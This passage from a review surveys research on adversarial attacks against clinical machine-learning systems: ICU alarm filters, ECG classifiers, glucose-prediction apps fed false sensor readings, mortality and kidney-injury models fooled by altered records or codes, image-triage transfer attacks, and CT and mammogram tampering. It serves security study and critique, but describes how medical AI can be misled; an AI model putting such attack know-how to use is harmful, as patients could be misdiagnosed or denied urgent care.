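where s(x) is the filter's score that the alarm is genuine and t is the cutoff. A filter of this kind can only remove alarms. It cannot find a patient whom the rule missed, so adding it leaves sensitivity the same or lowers it, even if nobody interferes.

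Tampering makes the difference larger. To stop a plain heart-rate alarm, an attacker has to make a large change to the trace so that the heart rate looks normal, whereas a filtered alarm can be stopped by pushing s(x) below the cutoff while the rule is still met.

Another weakness of the organisers' 2015 program is that its pulse signal can overrule the ECG, so a false pulse reading could silence a genuine alarm that an ECG-only alarm would have sounded. Combining two sensors protects the patient only if neither can overrule the other on its own. The second sensor is also sometimes unavailable, as about 6% of the VTaC alarms had no usable pulse signal.

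One remedy is to let the filter pass doubtful cases to a person. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) built a filter that keeps an alarm, suppresses it or defers it for review. They required, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the suppressed alarms be genuine. On the standard test set of 482 alarms, the filter suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones, about two out of 137.

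The budget limits the share of suppressed alarms that are genuine, whereas a clinician would ask what share of genuine alarms the filter suppresses. In Syed and Yasaei's larger set of repeated tests, the filter silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms (2.4%) with a 5% budget. With a 10% budget it silenced 690, so a hospital that accepted "10% risk" could be losing 16% of its genuine alarms.

The statistical guarantee also assumes that each new alarm is an independent draw from the same source as the alarms used for calibration. Syed and Yasaei acknowledged that this does not hold exactly even in their own data, where several alarms often come from one recording. An attacker's altered signals would break it completely. "Certified" in their title refers to an error rate in ordinary use, not a guarantee against deliberate changes to the input.

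### The founding result on heart traces

*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, is the standard evidence that deliberate changes can mislead an ECG model. The team used 8,528 public single-lead ECG recordings, each lasting from nine seconds to about a minute. The model had to label each one as normal, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm or noise. It was a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a competition on the same data, and it labelled 88% of the test recordings correctly.

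The researchers had full knowledge of the model and could edit the recording files directly. They altered the atrial fibrillation traces so that the model would classify them as normal, and altered the other recordings so that it would give them any incorrect label. The model then misclassified 74% of the test recordings it had previously classified correctly.

Earlier methods, borrowed from work on images, left small square steps in the trace that no heart produces. Han and colleagues kept their changes smooth and asked two clinicians, one a heart-rhythm specialist, to compare 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average, the clinicians judged that both traces showed the same diagnosis in 246.5 pairs. In another test, they tried to identify the altered trace in each pair. They succeeded 95% of the time with the older method and 62% with the smooth one, compared with 50% expected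 from guessing. With the smooth method, the specialist did only slightly better than the other clinician, at 65% against 59%.

Two readers are too few to show what clinicians in general would notice. They also knew that one trace in each pair was false, which a doctor on a ward would not know, so 62% probably overstates how often doctors would catch an alteration in practice.

Han and colleagues also tested whether their altered traces were rare flukes. They made 1,000 random variations of one altered trace, and the model got every one wrong, so ordinary disturbance might trigger the same errors. The team added that using statistics to read ECGs is not itself the fault. Small changes to a trace don't easily mislead people because they rely on coarse features, such as the gap between beats, and a model could do the same.

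### From edited files to a living patient

Altering an ECG while it is being recorded is much harder than editing a saved file, because the heart rate varies, electronic filters remove part of any added signal, and the timing is uncertain. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) built a classifier that sorted single heartbeats into five types with 93.4% accuracy, then designed alterations with full knowledge of it. In simulation, the best alteration worked on up to 65.4% of beats. When the team added the interfering signal to a healthy volunteer's ECG during recording, three to five of the 40 attempts in each two-minute trial produced a false abnormal beat.

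That is a success rate of roughly 10%. In the control recordings, which had no interference, the classifier wrongly reported about 12 abnormal beats in two minutes, more errors than the attack added. Ono and colleagues noted that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious, and concluded that the attack would need hospital staff with access to both the device and the details of the model. They did not test the more dangerous case, in which the interference hides a real arrhythmia.

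Their attacker knew the model. An attacker without that knowledge would have to rely on transfer, in which an alteration made for one model also works on another. Transfer worked in the 2018 image tests. *Decorrelative network architecture* attributes it to the fact that models trained for the same task often learn the same useful but fragile patterns. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, reported uneven transfer. One alteration designed for a whole set of recordings succeeded 82% of the time on the model it was made for, 58% and 31% on two other designs, and 29% to 35% on recordings from other collections. They did not test a physical device.

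Work from 2026 considers attacks that leave the signal unchanged. Some monitors give a set of plausible diagnoses instead of a single one, and adjust how cautious they are as doctors confirm or correct earlier cases. *ConformalShift* (2026) examined what happens when an attacker changes only the order in which such a monitor processes its cases. The traces, classifier outputs and confirmed diagnoses stay the same, but the monitor's decisions can change because each case adjusts the threshold for the next. The tests covered two ECG datasets and two types of classifier. Verifying each recording would not detect this attack, so data integrity checks also have to cover the order of the cases.

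### A glucose monitor that receives false readings

The clearest case of possible physical harm concerns diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can lower it to a life-threatening level. Some phone apps predict the user's glucose for the next half-hour or hour and recommend an insulin dose.

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, examined how false sensor readings would affect an app that predicts blood glucose. They assumed an attacker who could change the continuous glucose sensor's readings before the app used them. The attacker could see but not alter the user's records of meals, insulin doses and finger-prick results, and knew nothing about the model's internals. The attacker aimed to make the app predict high glucose when the user's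 level was normal or already low.

The company behind the app the researchers had in mind does not disclose its model, so they used a published one instead. They tested it on eight weeks of public records from each of six people with type 1 diabetes. Before any interference, the predictions were typically off by about 18 mg/dL, which is accurate enough to tell a normal glucose level from a high one in most cases. The false readings increased the error for every patient.

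| True glucose level | Least affected patient | Most affected patient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal, after a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low, fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low, after a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The table shows how often the system wrongly classed the patient as having high glucose. The bottom two rows are the most worrying, because the patient needs sugar but the app would recommend insulin. Elnawawy and colleagues say this could cause a fatal overdose. However, their experiment tested only the system's predictions and involved no pump, calculated dose or patient. They knew of no real attack on a glucose system.

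The experiment mainly demonstrates the danger of relying on one unverified sensor, a danger that existed before anyone added a model. The false readings were in the high range, and a model that receives high readings should predict high glucose. A careful person working from the same numbers and a printed dosing chart would make the same mistake.

The model accounts for the differences between patients. Predictions for one person failed almost every time, while those for another held up in more than half of the after-meal tests. Elnawawy and colleagues suspected that a richer personal history had made some models harder to manipulate, but they did not test this. If they are right, an average success rate would hide which users are at greatest risk, and manufacturers would need to report results for each patient.

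### Who checks the reading

In intensive care, a nurse can look at the patient, feel for a pulse and compare the ECG with the blood pressure trace. These checks are good, but a nurse usually makes them because an alarm has sounded, so a filter that silences alarms also removes the prompt to check.

Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* that patients use most personal heart monitors and glucose systems without continuous medical supervision, and connect them to equipment from several manufacturers. An app's maker may not know which sensor a customer will pair with the app. Elnawawy and colleagues add that hospitals normally have more money for security than households.

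Users can catch errors more easily with a glucose sensor than with a wearable heart monitor. A person with diabetes can check the sensor against a finger-prick test, and will often feel unwell when glucose is low. These checks fail during sleep, and low glucose can itself cause confusion. The wearer of a heart monitor has no comparable test, and many irregular rhythms cause no symptoms. A wearable ECG also typically records a single lead.

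An extra sensor doesn't fix the problem of a wearer who wants a false result. Such a wearer has the device for weeks and can let someone else wear it. The motive may be to show an employer a healthy heart or to get treatment. *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie, 2025) adds misleading a relative or a court and making a false insurance claim. Ono and colleagues suggest that a patient might fake a normal rhythm to avoid paying for treatment.

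Deshpande and colleagues tested whether software could detect the substitution. They recorded 54 people, most of them young, during seven activities such as sitting, climbing stairs and running. Then they mixed pieces of one person's trace into another's in six ways, always from the same activity, and trained networks to detect the joins. The best networks were right about 98% of the time on the subtler mixtures and over 99.5% of the time on the most fragmented ones.

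These results are strong for four-second segments of data, but a monitor worn all day produces 21,600 of them. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of genuine segments, it would flag an honest wearer more than 400 times a day. An insurer would have to look for many flags close together before drawing any conclusion.

The study also treats a fully replaced recording as a separate problem. A trace that comes entirely from another person has no joins to detect, so the software must check whose heart produced it, which presumably requires an earlier recording accepted as the wearer's.

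### What carries over to devices on sale

Han, Ono, Elnawawy and their colleagues all attacked research models. Commercial devices use different electronics, signal preprocessing and training data, and manufacturers seldom publish the details. Mitra and colleagues judged 11 of 15 authorised devices vulnerable to false data by matching public documents with known flaws in connected equipment. For seven of the devices, they had to guess the learning method. Their result identifies devices worth testing, but does not show that any of them would fail.

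Some of the attacks also assume machine learning that a product may not contain. Syed and Yasaei describe their alarm filter as a research artefact with no connection to any clinical system, and a hospital whose monitors still use plain rules does not face the risks of a learned filter. Mitra and colleagues noted in 2025 that the automated insulin delivery systems on the market did not use machine learning, although they expected it to arrive soon. Regulators do not review some wearables sold for general wellness, so outsiders may know even less about what those contain.

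Finely computed changes to an ECG seem the least likely to work on a commercial device. In the only physical test described here, they lost most of their effect between the computer and the electrode, and they weaken further on a model the attacker doesn't know. This conclusion is tentative because Ono and colleagues ran that test in 2021 with one volunteer and a prototype, and a better-equipped team might do better.

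Plainly false readings carry over much more easily, whether they come from a flawed monitor such as the Contec CMS8000 or from the person wearing the sensor. Accidental errors also enter through the readings. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of problem reports to the FDA about devices with machine learning, in which more than 80% of the events involved missing or wrong data at the point of capture.

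## Sepsis and deterioration scores built on patient records

A sepsis score uses far fewer numbers than a heart monitor does. Its inputs are the entries that staff, monitors and laboratories add to a patient's electronic record over hours or days. Researchers have shown that changing a few of these entries can reverse a model's prediction, though mostly under conditions an attacker would rarely have in a hospital. Some similar models also miss patients in obvious danger when the record has not been altered.

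### From a patient's record to an alert

Each entry in a record consists of a kind of measurement, a value and a time. Write x_T for everything in the record up to time T. The model then estimates

s(x_T) ≈ the probability that the event happens between T and T + h

where h is the horizon, or how far ahead the model looks. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, set h to 90 minutes for sepsis and 12 hours for death in hospital. The model recalculates the score as new entries arrive and compares it with the cutoff t each time.

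Measurements enter patient records at uneven intervals. In the emergency department data that Keoliya and colleagues used for sepsis, vital signs appeared every minute and a test such as sodium about every two hours. Many models need a value for every measurement in every hour, so developers have to fill the gaps. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) filled each gap with the last recorded value, or with a normal value if there was no earlier one, and marked which values had been measured.

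An untested patient starts out looking healthy to the model. A marker for missing results partly corrects this, because a model can learn that a missing lactate result often means no doctor was worried enough to order the test. A sepsis model presented at a meeting of the American Medical Informatics Association uses such gaps as input. Treatments carry similar information. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), a public benchmark, includes fluids, antibiotics and drugs that raise blood pressure, and the sepsis model from the records company Epic uses clinicians' orders. Someone could therefore shift such a score by cancelling a test or entering an order, without falsifying any measurement.

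Pias and colleagues chose the warning cutoff separately, using patients they had kept out of training. They tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 to find the best balance between missed deaths and false warnings. For the main models they settled on 0.22, so a warning required an estimated 22% risk of death.

Each recalculation gives the score another chance to cross the cutoff. If a well patient had a 1% chance of a false alert every hour, and the hours were independent, the chance of at least one false alert in a day would be

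1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

and about 52% over three days. Consecutive scores resemble each other, so the real figures would be lower, but a long stay still produces more false alerts than a short one.

Some models' scores jump without any tampering, even when little has changed in the patient's record, so a hospital using such a model could not treat a sudden jump as suspicious. Keoliya and colleagues measured how fast scores changed between moments up to ten minutes apart. On two tasks that involved predicting dangerous blood results, the scores of Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model, changed more than 400 times as fast as those of any other model they tested.

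### Why a record is harder to alter than an image

A patient record gives an attacker far fewer values to change than an image does. An image model typically takes in more than 100,000 pixel values, and an attacker can change all of them slightly. In one of the emergency department datasets that Keoliya and colleagues used, the median patient had only four sets of vital signs. Changes to a record therefore usually have to be large enough to notice, as with a glucose trace.

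The values also constrain each other, sometimes through chemistry. Blood acidity (pH), bicarbonate and carbon dioxide pressure obey the equation

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure))

With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L and carbon dioxide at 40 mmHg, the Henderson-Hasselbalch equation gives a pH of 7.40. If someone changes only the carbon dioxide value, to 55 mmHg, the equation gives 7.26, which doesn't match the recorded pH of 7.40. Small mismatches are normal because the values may come from different blood samples, but one this large should prompt a check of the record.

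Plausibility is difficult to define for altered records. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) uses 247 rules to define plausible inputs to a model that predicts death within four years from answers to a health survey. Attacks with full knowledge of the model succeeded 33% to 65% of the time, depending on the method, and 97.6% of the altered answers satisfied the rules.

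However, one of the rules caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, and another requires everyone with diabetes to have a glucose level well above average. These rules would reject many genuine records on any hospital ward, so passing them is weak evidence that an altered record would look right to a doctor.

### Which measurements change the prediction

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) wanted to find the entries that clinicians should check most carefully. They used 37,559 intensive care records from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and trained a neural network to predict whether a patient would die in the hospital. Each record held six vital signs and 13 laboratory values for each of 48 hours, or 912 entries. The network identified 81% of the patients who died, and 41% of its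 predictions of death were correct.

The simulated attacker knew everything about the network and could change any entry. For each patient the network had classified correctly, the attacker searched for a small set of changes that would reverse the prediction. Changing about 3% of the entries, or roughly 27 of the 912, was enough for more than half of the survivors. No change exceeded 15% of that measurement's range in the data. It was harder to make the network predict survival for a dying patient, which is the more dangerous error.

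The search relied most on sodium, carbon dioxide pressure and bicarbonate to make survivors look as if they were dying. It relied on creatinine (a measure of kidney function), sodium and lactate to hide dying patients. Temperature mattered very little in either case. Recent hours generally mattered more than earlier ones.

These results probably overstate what an attacker could do, because Sun and colleagues did not strictly require the altered records to be plausible. Two of the three measurements that most influence a false prediction of death appear in the acidity equation, so changing only one of them could make the record contradict itself.

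Many of the 27 entries altered in the hourly grid were probably numbers that no laboratory had reported, because laboratories rarely test the same patient every hour and Sun and colleagues filled the gaps with the patient's own average. A real attacker could change only results that exist. This might take fewer edits, since one false result would also change the filled entries around it, but the attacker could no longer alter each hour separately.

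### Changing diagnosis codes

Other studies alter the codes that record a patient's diagnoses and drugs. A code is either present or absent, so an attacker has to add, remove or replace a whole code.

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) tested models that predict heart failure, kidney disease and dementia from insurance claims. The attacker could see the models' scores but not their workings, and could replace up to five diagnosis codes with others from the same category. The average patient had about 40 visits with four or five codes each. Averaged across three models, the attack reversed the prediction for 12% to 15% of test patients, compared with about 1% for random replacements. Success varied widely by model, from 3% to 27%.

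Watson and Al Moubayed reported in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* that an earlier attack, which used a mortality model's internals, cut the model's accuracy from 81% to 43%.

*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on four models that predicted how long each patient would go before developing acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The data covered 77,809 patients at an American university hospital, with an average of 66 medical codes each. The attacker could submit records and see the predictions, but knew nothing else about the models.

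The study imposed two medical limits. Any new code had to be closely related to an existing one and often appear alongside it in real records. The whole altered record had to stay at least 90% similar to the original, as measured by a separate neural network.

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues measured the attack's effect with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores 0.5 and a fully reversed ranking scores 0. Before the attack, the four models scored between 0.62 and 0.71 on 3,549 test patients. After the attacker altered every patient's record, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.08, which means they generally ranked the patients in most danger as the safest.

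This collapse is much less alarming than it looks, because the attacker edited all 3,549 records and used the patients' true outcomes to decide which way to push each prediction. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might know from early medical judgement which patients are most urgent. That is plausible for patients who are already visibly ill, but early judgement would not reveal the exact order in which thousands of people later develop kidney injury.

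The single-patient example is more realistic. The attack made 11 changes to a record of 44 codes and shortened the predicted time to kidney injury from 6.0 to 4.3 (the true figure was 6.9), which made the case look more urgent. The similarity score was still 0.96, although the number of changes equalled a quarter of the original codes. Across all the attacks, the attacker most often added a diagnosis of heart attack. A cardiologist would not consider that a small change for someone with heart disease, though it may be small by a neural network's measure.

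### The missing studies of sepsis alerts

None of these experiments attacked a sepsis alert or tested a commercial product, such as the sepsis tool that the FDA cleared in 2026. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attacked a sepsis alert either. Researchers have planted backdoors in mortality models, but death is easier to study because it is recorded explicitly, while researchers have to work out when sepsis began by applying a clinical definition.

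Recent work on sepsis mostly concerns robustness to ordinary variation. *CSRA* (2026) adds plausible variations of patients' records to the training data so that a model can predict sepsis from a shorter period of observation, but it does not consider an attacker. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) comes closer to studying manipulation, but it examines models that recommend treatment for sepsis. One of its tests adds random noise to creatinine and leaves blood pressure and related measurements unchanged, on the assumption that a sound model's recommendations should barely change. That assumption is debatable because sepsis can kill by causing kidney failure.

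Sepsis scores use many of the same vital signs and laboratory results as mortality models, so they probably share some of the weaknesses, though the size of the effect could be quite different. A model that predicts 90 minutes ahead may depend even more on the latest few results, and a score that uses clinical orders has inputs that Sun and colleagues did not test.

### Models that miss plain deterioration

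Pias and colleagues tested whether a model's score rises when a patient is plainly in danger, a more basic property that they call responsiveness. They took records of intensive care patients who had survived with healthy vital signs and replaced one or more of those signs with critically high or low values. These changes, with some further variations, produced 177,507 test cases for models that predict death in hospital. The table shows how often three of the models gave a warning.

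| Model | One vital sign critical | Several vital signs critical |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Neural network that first processes each measurement separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

In one test, body temperature fell below 34 °C (severe hypothermia), but the third model put the risk of death between 1% and 8%, below its 22% cutoff. Pias and colleagues also created 12 cases in which vital signs worsened over 48 hours, and two doctors confirmed that all 12 patients were at high risk. On average, the models identified 44% of them as high risk.

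Logistic regression does badly because it gives each input a fixed weight, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as that input increases, whereas very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous. Neural networks can learn a U-shaped relationship, but they need examples of extreme values, and most values in the training data lay near the middle of the range. Generating extra examples of patients who died barely helped. A newer type of network, the transformer, responded better but still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

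Prompt treatment may be another reason. Intensive care staff treat a critical value as soon as they see it, and many patients with such values survive. A model trained on their records could correctly learn that these patients rarely die, which would make it useless as an alarm.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases. Pias and colleagues labelled the rest using published ranges, counting any patient with persistently critical values as a death. Some of the cases are also unlikely, such as two days of dangerously abnormal breathing with every other vital sign normal. An uncertain prediction might be reasonable for such a patient, but missing cases in which several vital signs are critical at once is harder to excuse.

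The main security consequence of these gaps is that the model can fail without an attacker. Even if a hospital encrypted every message and verified every sensor, the model would still fail to flag some very sick patients. Attack studies tend to obscure these failures because they usually count only predictions that were correct before the attack. The network that Sun and colleagues attacked already missed 19 of every 100 patients who died.

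Responsiveness can also conflict with resistance to attack. One common way to make a model robust is to limit how quickly its score can change:

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ K × ‖x − x′‖

Here K is a fixed limit on how much the score can change per unit of change in the record, so a smaller K means a steadier score. If a patient's score is 0.05 and the cutoff is 0.22, the record has to change by at least 0.17/K before an alert sounds. Halving K doubles this minimum, both for an attacker trying to cause a false alert and for a patient who is really getting worse. Pias and colleagues warn that optimising for this kind of robustness could make clinical models even less sensitive. If a developer reports only resistance to attack, the model could therefore be one that hardly reacts to any change, including real deterioration.

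### What would still work on a ward

None of the attack studies showed altered records to nurses or doctors, so any estimate of how well the attacks would work in a hospital is based on judgement.

The code attacks assume that the attacker can try many versions of a record and see the score each time. Ye and colleagues point out that companies offer risk models as online services, where this might be possible. But a score built into a hospital's record system normally uses the patient's live chart, so each attempt would be a real edit, under somebody's login, that colleagues could see. An attacker with a copy of the model could avoid this, but assuming access to a copy is a much stronger assumption than "black-box" suggests.

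Repeat tests would limit attacks on vital signs and laboratory results. A false lactate result strongly affects the score only until the next genuine one arrives, so an attacker would have to keep falsifying results or act just before an important decision. With sepsis, even a few hours' delay may cause harm. False diagnosis codes could last much longer, since staff rarely recheck a patient's old diagnoses, but they should have less effect on a score based mainly on the last few hours of data.

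Chart review would probably catch a heart attack added to the patient's history, or a carbon dioxide value that doesn't fit the pH. It is less likely to catch a creatinine result that is slightly too low, especially if the previous result was also false.

A nurse who sees that a patient is confused, cold or breathing fast can call a doctor whatever the score is. This is the best protection against a hidden case of sepsis, and it also helps when the model simply fails to respond. It works less well against the changes that Sun and colleagues found most effective, because nobody can see sodium, creatinine or lactate by looking at a patient. A nurse could easily notice a false temperature, but temperature was among the measurements that affected the model least.

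## Systems that prioritise medical images

A scan can be judged by eye, whereas a lactate result cannot, and a radiologist will look at every scan that triage software scores, usually within hours. The radiologist's reading corrects many software errors, but only after the scan has waited in the queue. It also fails when someone has altered the scan well enough to mislead the radiologist as well as the software.

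### How a scan moves up the reading list

Many radiology departments read scans in the order they arrive. Triage software checks each scan on arrival for a few time-critical conditions, such as a stroke from a blocked artery, bleeding inside the skull or a collapsed lung. If its score for a condition passes a cutoff, the software alerts a chosen clinician or moves the scan up the list. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines this type of software as giving clinicians no other information from its analysis. Radiologists still read the scans it doesn't flag, so an attacker who misleads only the software can usually cause no more than a delay.

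Delays matter more for some conditions than others, so manipulation can do the most harm where the software helps most. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites one deployment in which software cut the median time to detect bleeding in the skull from 512 minutes to 19, and another in which patients with a blocked brain artery reached treatment 23 minutes sooner. The LungIMPACT trial found no significant time saving for lung cancer, which develops over months.

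Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues estimated the delays in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020). They timed 1,408 examinations at a university hospital in Hamburg and used the results to simulate about a million chest X-rays. The software looked for eight findings and gave a collapsed lung the highest priority. The table shows the time in minutes until the radiologist finished the report.

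| Reading order | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 | 890 | 80 |
| Software decides | 36 | 1,178 | 114 |
| Software decides, with a limit on waiting time | 39 | 979 | 114 |
| Perfect software | 30 | 320 | 132 |

The software more than halved the average wait for X-rays showing a collapsed lung but lengthened the longest wait. It missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and those X-rays could drop behind everything it ranked as more urgent. A more sensitive setting missed only 5% but increased the longest wait further, to 1,293 minutes, probably because it also wrongly flagged more X-rays, which put more of them ahead of each missed case.

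Baltruschat and colleagues did not simulate an attacker, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the delay one could cause. If someone made a collapsed lung look normal to the software, the X-ray would wait about as long as a normal one, 114 minutes on average. That is three times the usual wait for a collapsed lung with the software, though only 34 minutes more than in a department without it. The limit on waiting time prevents the longest delays but leaves this average unchanged. The extra time would make no difference to many patients, but a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart, can kill before the X-ray is read.

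Adding many false flags to the list would do less damage. In the simulation, the software's benefit almost disappeared as false flags increased, because nearly all X-rays were marked urgent. The department would then read X-rays in roughly the order they arrived, as it did before it had the software.

### Faint changes that mislead only the model

The 2018 image experiments described earlier used changes too faint for a person to see. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that an expert may easily catch this kind of attack, because the software's answer does not match what the image shows. A radiologist who opens an unflagged scan and finds a large bleed will know that the software was wrong, but she will probably not suspect an attack, since triage software misses some bleeds anyway.

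Researchers disagree about how much an attacker would need to know to make such changes work. Early studies assumed the attacker knew a great deal. Even in the 2018 black-box attack, the attacker had a stand-in model with the same architecture as the target.

In *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023) summarise the argument that a change prepared on one medical imaging model may also work on others, because most published models use a few standard architectures. They also report that Ma and colleagues found that models fail after smaller changes to medical images than to everyday photographs.

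Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested how similar the stand-in has to be to the target model. They objected that Ma's attackers had full knowledge of the model, and that every earlier black-box study in medical imaging had trained the stand-in and the target on the same data. In their own experiments, which used eye photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph node tissue, the attacker could neither see the target model nor submit queries to it.

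One question was whether pretraining matters. Developers often start from a model that has already learned from ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs, and then train it further on medical images. Two models with this shared start may keep some of the same weaknesses. Bortsova and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random abnormal image above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for chest X-rays when the attacker had the same training data:

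| Attacker's stand-in model | Both models trained from scratch | Both models pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Different architecture | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Same architecture | 0.48 | 0.31 |

With pretraining, an attacker who had the wrong architecture could still reduce the target's performance to chance. The effect was even stronger for eye photographs, where the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00 when the architectures matched. This meant the model ranked every healthy eye as more diseased than every diseased one. But pretraining weakened the attack on tissue slides. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that the more a model's ordinary performance gained from pretraining, the more easily attacks transferred to it.

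Private training data made the attack less effective. When the attacker's stand-in model was trained on different X-rays from the target, the attack lowered the AUC of a target trained from scratch to 0.56 instead of 0.48, and to 0.65 if the architecture differed as well. The two sets of X-rays came from the same source, so a company's private collection would probably differ more from the attacker's data. The attack had almost no effect on targets trained from scratch on a small private set.

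An older result that Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe fits this pattern. Shah and colleagues used one ordinary network to prepare altered eye photographs, then tested them on two other systems. Accuracy fell by 45% in another ordinary network and by 0.6% in a system that looked for specific lesions.

An attacker needs a model that resembles the target, but not full knowledge of the target itself. Both sides of the dispute are right about some products. A triage tool with its own architecture and private data would probably resist such an attack fairly well, while one assembled from public parts might not. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to disclose less about how they built a system, but not less about how they tested it. That would make it harder for attackers to build a similar model, but also harder for hospitals to learn which products share the same parts.

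Bortsova and colleagues found that changes strong enough to work well without access to the target system began to be visible, which makes an attack harder to hide. They judged visibility by eye and with a numerical measure of similarity, but said that a blinded test with medical experts would be better.

### Many products on one foundation model

Developers increasingly build on foundation models, which are large models, trained on huge image collections, that many products can use. This trend favours attackers because products from competing companies may share most of their workings.

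Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested seven of these models, which analyse microscope images of tissue. They used one public model, UNI2-h, to create a single faint pattern, then added it to every test image. When UNI2-h sorted the altered images of bowel tissue into nine types, its accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing. The pattern also worked on models that had not been used to create it. Accuracy fell from 96% to 49% for Prov-GigaPath and from 97% to 26% for Virchow2. On a separate collection of tumour images, accuracy fell by about 20%.

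This is the best evidence that public models reduce what an attacker has to know, but it has limits. Wang and colleagues left each foundation model unchanged and added only a simple classifier on top, whereas a company might retrain the whole model for its own task. They also did not test whether pathologists would notice the pattern. Finally, they used tissue slides rather than urgent scans, so the result applies to triage only if triage products come to rely on shared models in the same way.

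*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) provides little evidence about software that can read an X-ray. The study tested 3,500 combinations of model, attack and dataset, and reported that images altered to fool one transformer, a newer type of network, also fooled another more than 91% of the time. But it used models trained on everyday photographs and never taught them the medical task. Such models would give wrong answers for most medical images even if nobody had altered them, and the study counted every wrong answer as a successful attack. That could also explain its main finding, that success was almost unrelated to the size of the change.

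### Altered anatomy that misleads people too

An attack that changes what the scan shows does not depend on the model's design. If an attacker removes a tumour from the scan, any competent model should report that there is none, and so should a radiologist. The harm is then a wrong diagnosis rather than only a delay.

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) gave the first thorough demonstration in *CT-GAN*, using software to add lung nodules to some CT scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. Thirty had false nodules added, 30 had real nodules removed and 20 were genuine.

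Each radiologist read every scan, giving 90 readings for each type of alteration. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings of scans with false nodules, and agreed that a third of those patients needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They found no cancer in 81 of the 90 readings of scans with nodules removed. The paper's summaries give a slightly higher success rate for removal, at 94% or 96%. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the radiologists read the genuine scans almost perfectly.

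Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. The false nodules still misled them in 60% to 70% of cases, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and the removals in almost 90%. These percentages are rough because there were only five scans of each type. The radiologists also began to doubt genuine nodules.

A lung cancer detection program that had won a million-dollar competition did no better than the radiologists. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with false nodules and found none in 26 of the 30 scans with nodules removed. The team also intercepted scans on a working hospital's network during a security test, which went further than most demonstrations of archive and network flaws described earlier.

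Two years later, Zhou and colleagues compared how a model and radiologists read altered mammograms. They trained the model on images from women screened in Pittsburgh, then used other software to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms or remove it from abnormal ones. The model changed its answer on 69.1% of the test images it had first classified correctly. It did so for 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer inserted.

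The model's AUC was 0.82 on genuine mammograms and 0.94 on altered ones when Zhou and colleagues labelled each altered image by what it now appeared to show, so the model read the altered images more reliably than the genuine ones. Making a model less sensitive to faint noise, for example by adversarial training, would not correct this kind of error, because the model was right about the image it received.

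Five breast radiologists then looked at a mix of real and altered mammograms and judged which were altered. Afterwards they studied 100 altered images next to the originals and repeated the test with new mammograms.

| Years in breast imaging | Altered images spotted, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
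| 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

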